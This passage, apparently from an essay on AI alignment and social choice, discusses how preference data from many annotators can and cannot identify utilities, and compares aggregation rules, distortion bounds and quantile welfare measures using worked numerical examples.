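In the second row, A and B split the votes of the same people. When the means are equal, the share choosing C is ¼ + arcsin(c)/(2π), where c is the correlation between C's lead over A and its lead over B, so the observer can work out c from the share. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify all the means and covariances, even when the means differ, as long as the utilities are jointly normal and no answer's utility is redundant. The result holds after they set each annotator's average utility across the answers to zero and fix one overall scale.

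Here the assumption of normality takes the place of a common error scale. If everyone whose favourite is C cared ten times as much as the model implies, their rankings would stay the same, and so would their choices among any number of answers, but the mean utility of C would be much higher. Only the assumption of normality rules this out, because the new distribution would not be normal. Setting everyone's average utility to zero also removes any information about who is better off, so an egalitarian would again need another source for that information.

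### Response times

The time an annotator takes to choose can indicate how strongly she prefers one answer. Drift-diffusion models, which come from psychology, describe a person who gathers noisy evidence until it reaches the boundary for one of the two answers. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at a speed proportional to the utility gap, so people with strong preferences decide quickly and consistently, while people who are nearly indifferent take longer.

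In the earlier population, one third choose the first answer with probability 0.9 and two thirds choose it with probability 0.3. If everyone has the same boundary and the same amount of noise, the model predicts an average response time of 0.73 for the first group and 0.94 for the second, where 1 is the average for an indifferent person. Choices of the first answer take 0.81 on average and choices of the second answer take 0.93, because more of the people choosing the first answer feel strongly about it. In the mirror-image population, these two averages are swapped. The observer can therefore tell a mean gap of +0.17 from one of −0.17, even though both win rates are 50 percent and nobody recorded who answered.

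*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times and choices together can recover the average preference of an anonymous population. The method works even when the boundary is unknown, because it can estimate the boundary from the same data. Standard datasets do not yet include response times, though developers could easily record them.

The boundary must still be the same for everyone. If Ben demands more evidence than Ann before deciding, he will be slower and more consistent than she is, even if their utilities are the same. A unit of utility must also increase the rate at which evidence accumulates by the same amount for everyone. Someone who reads slowly, or in a second language, could look indifferent. Response times solve the problem caused by the curvature of F, but they replace the assumption of a common error scale with a similar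 assumption about how people make decisions.

### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. It fits scores to agree with as many of the annotators' choices as possible, rather than to match the win rates. With unlimited data, these scores follow the majority on every pair if any set of scores can. In the example with A, B and C, the estimator would rank A first.

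The method recovers the ranking by mean utility if people's utility gaps for each pair are symmetric around the mean gap. For every person whose gap is 3 above the mean, for instance, there must be another whose gap is 3 below it. A majority then prefers whichever answer has the higher mean utility. Many standard economic models of varied preferences have this symmetry. The proof also assumes that everyone's random errors come from the same distribution with the same scale.

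Symmetry fails in the cases where a minority's strong preferences matter most. In the 70/30 example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard RLHF, 51.2 percent of choices favour the option that lowers total utility, so the sign estimator selects that option too. It would also select the majority's preferred option on Pell Grants. Its advantage is that it avoids the Borda count's distortions when the majority is a good guide to the mean.

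Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. Its estimates differed from the population's average preferences on 8 percent of comparisons, compared with 12 percent for standard RLHF. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees. This suggests that the method can still work under moderate departures from symmetry. But the simulation had to assign each person a utility scale to define the true average, so it could not test whether that scale was right.

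### Keeping track of who answered

If developers recorded who made each choice and asked everyone many questions, they could fit a separate utility function for each annotator. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from such individual preferences. Their model allows people to differ in how strongly they care, but it measures strength using the same Bradley–Terry error scale for everyone, so careless annotators would still appear to have weak preferences.

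Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that collecting individual preferences does not determine how to combine them. Collecting more comparisons between answers would not determine this either, because an annotator who picks the answer she prefers is not weighing her own gain against anyone else's loss. To learn which aggregation rule annotators endorse, developers would have to ask them about such trade-offs directly, as the surveys on income and health do.

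## What follows for learning values from many people

A developer who knew how much every user valued every answer would still have to decide what the system should do when users disagree. The argument that data cannot make this decision for her has four steps:

1. What a system should do for a group depends on the rule for combining its members' welfare.
2. The available data fit several rules.
3. So the data alone do not select a rule.
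4. So designers add an assumption about welfare or make a moral choice, whether or not they say so.

### Whether the rules recommend different acts

One reply to step 1 is that the rules often lead to the same choice. If an option is better for everyone, utilitarians, prioritarians and followers of maximin all choose it. Even sparse data can be enough when people want the same thing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a training method that uses one comparison per user. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the system is free to give it, the method comes close to the highest average utility the group could have.

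Unanimity becomes rare as groups grow. If two people's tastes are unrelated, they will prefer the same one of two options half the time. Ten such people will all agree about once in 500 choices. Real tastes overlap, and aggregation rules can agree even when people don't, so conflicts between rules are less common than these figures suggest. But a system that is good at finding improvements will use up the ones everybody welcomes, leaving choices on which people disagree.

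Suppose a system divides 12 hours of tutoring between Ann and Ben. Both start with a welfare of zero, and each hour adds 2 units for Ann or 1 for Ben.

| Rule | Hours for Ann and Ben | Welfare of Ann and Ben | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 12 and 0 | 24 and 0 | 24 |
| Nash | 6 and 6 | 12 and 6 | 18 |
| Maximin | 4 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 16 |

If an earlier system left half the hours unused, its designers could have made both people better off without choosing an aggregation rule. Once a system uses all 12 hours, any change makes one person better off and the other worse off.

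Another reply is that a system can often give each person what she wants. Brodkey and colleagues imagine two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values its own favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0. A system that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of ½, while one that can tell the types apart achieves 1. Nobody has to lose in the second case, so no aggregation rule is needed. This reply applies to much of what people ask chatbots to do, although *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that personalised answers may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. The reply does not apply to tutoring hours, or to any other case where helping one person uses up something another person needs, so step 1 holds for those cases.

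### Whether simplicity could choose for us

Step 2 allows for data that rule out some rules. Choices between income distributions can exclude leximin, for example, and an observer who assumes a particular welfare function can exclude much more. But changing the assumed welfare function can often cancel out the effect of changing the rule.

Simplicity would be a poor guide to the reasons behind a society's choices, even if scientists sensibly use it to choose among the theories that fit their data. The simplest priority function is a straight line, which an observer can always make fit by treating the whole composite function as welfare. If she chose the simplest function, she would classify every prioritarian society as utilitarian, whatever its members believed.

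### The same problem for one person

Observers face a similar problem before they combine anyone's preferences. In 2018 the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observers cannot separate what a person wants from how she goes about getting it by looking at her behaviour alone. If a woman always takes the stairs, she may like stairs and act rationally, or dislike them and always act against her own interests, or have no preference and follow a fixed routine. Even knowing what she would do in every possible situation would not rule out any of these explanations.

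Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Absurd explanations like "she wants exactly what she does" are about as simple as any that fit. The truth is probably more complicated, because it includes particular weaknesses such as impatience and forgetfulness. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot infer all of them from behaviour. In everyday life, people make the reasonable assumption that regret and complaints are signs of error.

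Economists have trouble inferring people's preferences from their choices, even when people make no mistakes. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* points out that a choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the others on offer, and leaves the rest of the person's ranking unknown. It recommends asking people about hypothetical choices, because researchers can then offer any options they like. The answers may still mislead if respondents have less information than they would in real life.

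A mistake about one person can change the decision for a group. Suppose a service must show Ann and Ben the same feed. Ann prefers articles to videos by 1 unit of utility. Ben picks videos 90 percent of the time, which, under the Bradley–Terry formula, corresponds to a preference for videos of 2.2 units. The total then favours videos by 1.2. But suppose the videos play automatically, and this habit-forming feature raises the estimate of Ben's preference by 3 units without making him any better off. He actually prefers articles by 0.8, and the total favours articles by 1.8. The service would need a rule for weighing Ann's and Ben's interests if they disagreed, but here they both prefer articles and only seemed to disagree because the service misread Ben's choices.

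### Choices that nobody announced

Designers cannot avoid step 4 by training on the data alone. Standard training on annotators' comparisons, for example, applies a version of the Borda count even though nobody chose that rule.

In the 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed separating the size of a policy's benefits from their distribution. A policy would count as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they did. Analysts apply this idea by adding up what people are willing to pay for a policy. *What is the general Welfare?* discusses a review of criminal-justice research which acknowledges that this method gives more weight to the welfare of rich people, because they can pay more. Under this method, moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one would count as an improvement. Using the method therefore involves a judgement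 about distribution, even if the analyst chose it to avoid making one.

Designers can at least separate their factual assumptions from their moral choices. Later evidence might correct the factual assumption that all annotators make errors of the same size. But if designers hold on moral grounds that everyone's best and worst options should count equally, no measurement of the annotators would show that claim to be false.

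### Adding up utilities by default

Many researchers maximise average utility. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to support this, but acknowledge that the theorem is about preferences between lotteries, while their own utilities describe how much people value outcomes that are certain to happen.

The difference between the utilities implied by choices and vNM utilities can change the decision. Suppose Ann's choices imply utilities of 9 for answer A and 4 for answer B, while Ben's imply 0 and 4. The totals are 9 for A and 8 for B, so A ranks first. If each person's vNM utility is the square root of these numbers, the totals are 3 and 4, and B ranks first. Developers cannot rule this out by having annotators compare answers that are each given for sure. They could instead ask annotators whether they would rather have one answer for sure or a coin toss between two others. The replies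 would provide vNM utilities, but not a common scale for Ann and Ben.

A better defence of adding up utilities is that an AI system makes many small decisions. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions gives one of two people 3 units and takes 1 unit from the other, and chance determines who gains. Each person can expect to gain about 1,000 units in total, so both have reason to welcome the policy in advance. A more egalitarian rule that refused these trades could leave both worse off.

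This defence fails if the same person loses every time, since she would end up 1,000 units worse off. The low-income students in the earlier example about college grants could be in this position. Designers who add up utilities by default should therefore check whether losses fall repeatedly on the same people. This check doesn't require a full theory of welfare, but deciding how much repeated loss is acceptable still requires choosing an aggregation rule.

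### Learning the rule from judgements about fairness

Designers could ask the public to choose the aggregation rule. *What is the general Welfare?* argues that economists should use social welfare functions that express people's actual preferences, including their preferences about equity. It contrasts this approach with that of moral philosophers, who argue for a rule regardless of what members of society think.

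Judgements about the fairness of income distributions, like choices between them, do not separate diminishing marginal utility from priority for the worse off. A rule learned from such judgements can still guide other decisions about money for similar people, but it can go wrong when people get different amounts of welfare from the same income, as in the earlier example of dividing 30,000 between two people.

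The public also disagrees, so designers need a rule for combining people's views about rules. Suppose 45 percent of people favour the utilitarian division of the tutoring hours, 35 percent favour maximin and 20 percent favour Nash. The utilitarian division has the most supporters. But if the utilitarian and maximin supporters all rank Nash second, a 55 percent majority prefers Nash to the utilitarian division, and a 65 percent majority prefers it to maximin. Counting first choices and comparing the options in pairs therefore lead to different divisions, and a vote on which method to use would itself need a counting method.

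Even a unanimous public could be wrong. *What is the general Welfare?* acknowledges that some people may want to increase certain inequalities or favour discrimination against certain groups. If designers count these preferences, the system may help carry out the discrimination, but excluding them requires a moral judgement that did not come from the survey.

Defenders of this approach can reply that the alternative is to let a few designers impose their own opinions. Democracies also have no neutral way to choose a voting system, yet people still have good reason to prefer elections to rule by experts. This is a strong argument about who should have the authority to choose, but it does not show that the public's answer is correct. Designers are also still responsible for deciding whom to ask and which answers to exclude.

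### Limiting the loss from missing information

Designers could instead look for actions that turn out reasonably well whichever explanation of the data is right. Computer scientists use distortion to measure the loss from missing information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means a method can lose up to half the achievable average utility.

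In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility gaps multiplied by β. When β is large, people choose their preferred answer almost every time, whether the preference is strong or weak, so the data contain less information about total utility. The table gives the bounds for unlimited data.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per user | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry training |
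|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the third column is about β/2 and the last is about β²/4. The true worst case for Bradley–Terry training is at least about β, which makes it at least roughly twice as bad as the best guarantee. Gölz and colleagues note that this also applies to public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another on the list.

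An example shows why no method can avoid some loss. Let β be 5, and suppose about 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The two groups' preferences then balance out, and every answer wins half its comparisons against every other, so the data don't show which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. If there are many answers, a method can hardly do better than 0.08, so the special answer's average utility is about 2.5 times what the method achieves.

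If each user makes two or more comparisons, a method might find the special answer from patterns in individual users' choices. The lower bound still applies to methods that satisfy a common condition on voting rules, which limits how often a method can pick an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Bradley–Terry training and Nash learning both satisfy this condition.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best guarantee in the table. It treats training as a game in which two policies each produce an answer, and a policy scores well if users tend to prefer its answers to the other's. The goal is an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats on average. If one answer wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. If majorities form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each answer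 a third of the time.

The proof of its guarantee is short. Let s be the chance in the table's second column. Because of the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, a user with utilities u(x) and u(y) satisfies

probability of preferring x to y − ½ ≤ (β/4) × u(x) − (s − ½) × u(y).

Now let x come from the equilibrium policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the equilibrium on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of the right-hand side must then be at least zero too, which gives

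best average utility / equilibrium average utility ≤ (β/4)/(s − ½).

For β = 5, this is 1.25/0.493, or 2.53. The same argument works when developers keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, as long as they compare it with other policies that stay equally close.

Bradley–Terry training lacks this protection. In another example from Gölz and colleagues, most users love answer C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because the minority chooses B so reliably, so B receives a higher score than A. If the model has to stay close to earlier behaviour that almost never included C, training moves it towards B, even though A has a much higher average utility. The worst-case loss in such examples grows exponentially with β.

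### Hedging between rules

These guarantees limit the loss from not knowing people's utilities, but they measure that loss against the utilitarian average. Someone who doubts that utilities should be added up has no reason to treat low distortion as a sign that the system serves the group well.

Designers could extend the idea to several rules. The next table compares the score of each division of the tutoring hours with the best achievable score under each rule. The Nash score is the square root of the product of the two welfare levels.

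| Hours for Ann and Ben | Share of best total | Share of best Nash score | Share of best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 and 6 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 and 8 | 67% | 94% | 100% |

Giving each person 6 hours achieves at least 75 percent of the best score under each of the three rules, and no other division has a higher minimum. A designer who can't decide between the rules might reasonably choose this division.

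This compromise is itself an aggregation rule. Its designer has chosen which rules to include and has assumed that losing a quarter of the total is as bad as losing a quarter of the minimum. The result also depends on where the zero of welfare is set. If Ann and Ben both start at 10 instead of 0, the best compromise gives Ann about 6.3 hours. The compromise still has a practical advantage, because it limits the damage under every rule the designer included. Giving Ann all 12 hours, by comparison, would do as badly as possible if maximin were right.

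Brodkey and colleagues hedge between groups of users instead of between rules. With enough data, their method matches Nash learning's distortion guarantee simultaneously for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Each group's guarantee is relative to the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons the method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also increases as the smallest group shrinks. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

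This would help a minority whose interests disappear in the overall average, if designers put that minority on the list. It does not give extra weight to groups that are badly off. A poor group and a rich group can each come close to the best policy for their own members and still be very unequal.

### Rules that need less information

Some rules can be applied without measuring how much each person gains. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* proposes ranking policies by the utility of the person at a fixed position in the distribution, such as the median or the 25th percentile. Choosing a lower position means greater aversion to inequality, and choosing the lowest gives maximin.

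Suppose one policy gives five people utilities of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 1, 2, 6, 9 and 20. A planner who compares the median utilities picks the second policy, and one who compares the second-lowest utilities picks the first. Neither choice would change if the analyst rescaled the utilities in any way that preserved their order.

Quantiles can also be easier to learn than averages. Health researchers ask people to choose between ten years in poor health and a shorter time in full health. If 20 percent would accept six healthy years, and 45 percent would accept seven, the value at the 30th percentile lies between 0.6 and 0.7 of full health. The average could lie in a much wider range. But this method sets death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone, so it assumes a way to compare people. Annotators' comparisons between answers provide no such fixed points, so a developer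 who has only those comparisons cannot tell who is at the 30th percentile.

The main objection to a quantile rule is that it ignores almost everyone. In the example, the median planner would pick the second policy even if the two worst-off people got nothing from it. A planner can use other positions to break ties, but these have no effect when the policies' medians differ.

A quantile rule can also go against what everybody wants. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* proves that one measure based on the median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. For example, suppose a lottery gives 10 units of utility to one of three people at random and nothing to the others, and the alternative gives everyone 1. If people maximise expected utility, all three prefer the lottery, which is worth 3.3 to each of them. A society that maximises the expected utility of the median person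 chooses the alternative, because the median person in the lottery always gets nothing.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* changes the requirement that society's choices must meet. It allows both people and society to choose with some randomness, and requires society to choose one option more often than another if everyone would. This condition supports measures based on quantiles without comparing the strength of different people's preferences. It will appeal to people who think such comparisons are meaningless, but those who think they are only difficult may prefer a rough estimate to a rule that doesn't use them.

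### Leaving the choice until deployment

Designers could also train a system to predict what will happen and let someone else decide later how to weigh the results. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this approach for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30 percent chance of being ill. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat whenever the chance is above 20 percent, so she should treat this patient. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the same estimate means she should not.

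If developers build one set of costs into training, the model may stop distinguishing between patients whose differences do not matter under those costs. Developers cannot recover the lost information if the costs change. Gans proves that a model trained without built-in costs is at least as good for every later decision, provided that building them in makes extra information less valuable during training. He also shows that some common ways of weighting errors can violate this condition.

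For decisions that affect groups, a system could predict how each option would change people's incomes, health or hours of tutoring. It should not predict a single number for welfare, because choosing a scale for welfare may decide part of the moral question. A council could then choose among the three divisions of the tutoring hours, and it could change its mind the following year without retraining the system.

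This works only if the people who make the final decision can use the predictions well. Gans finds that building preferences into training can be better when users have trouble applying the right decision rule themselves. A council has time to compare three divisions, but a chatbot answers too many questions for anyone to weigh the interests each time. Its developers have to choose at least a default rule in advance, though they can publish it and make it easy to change.
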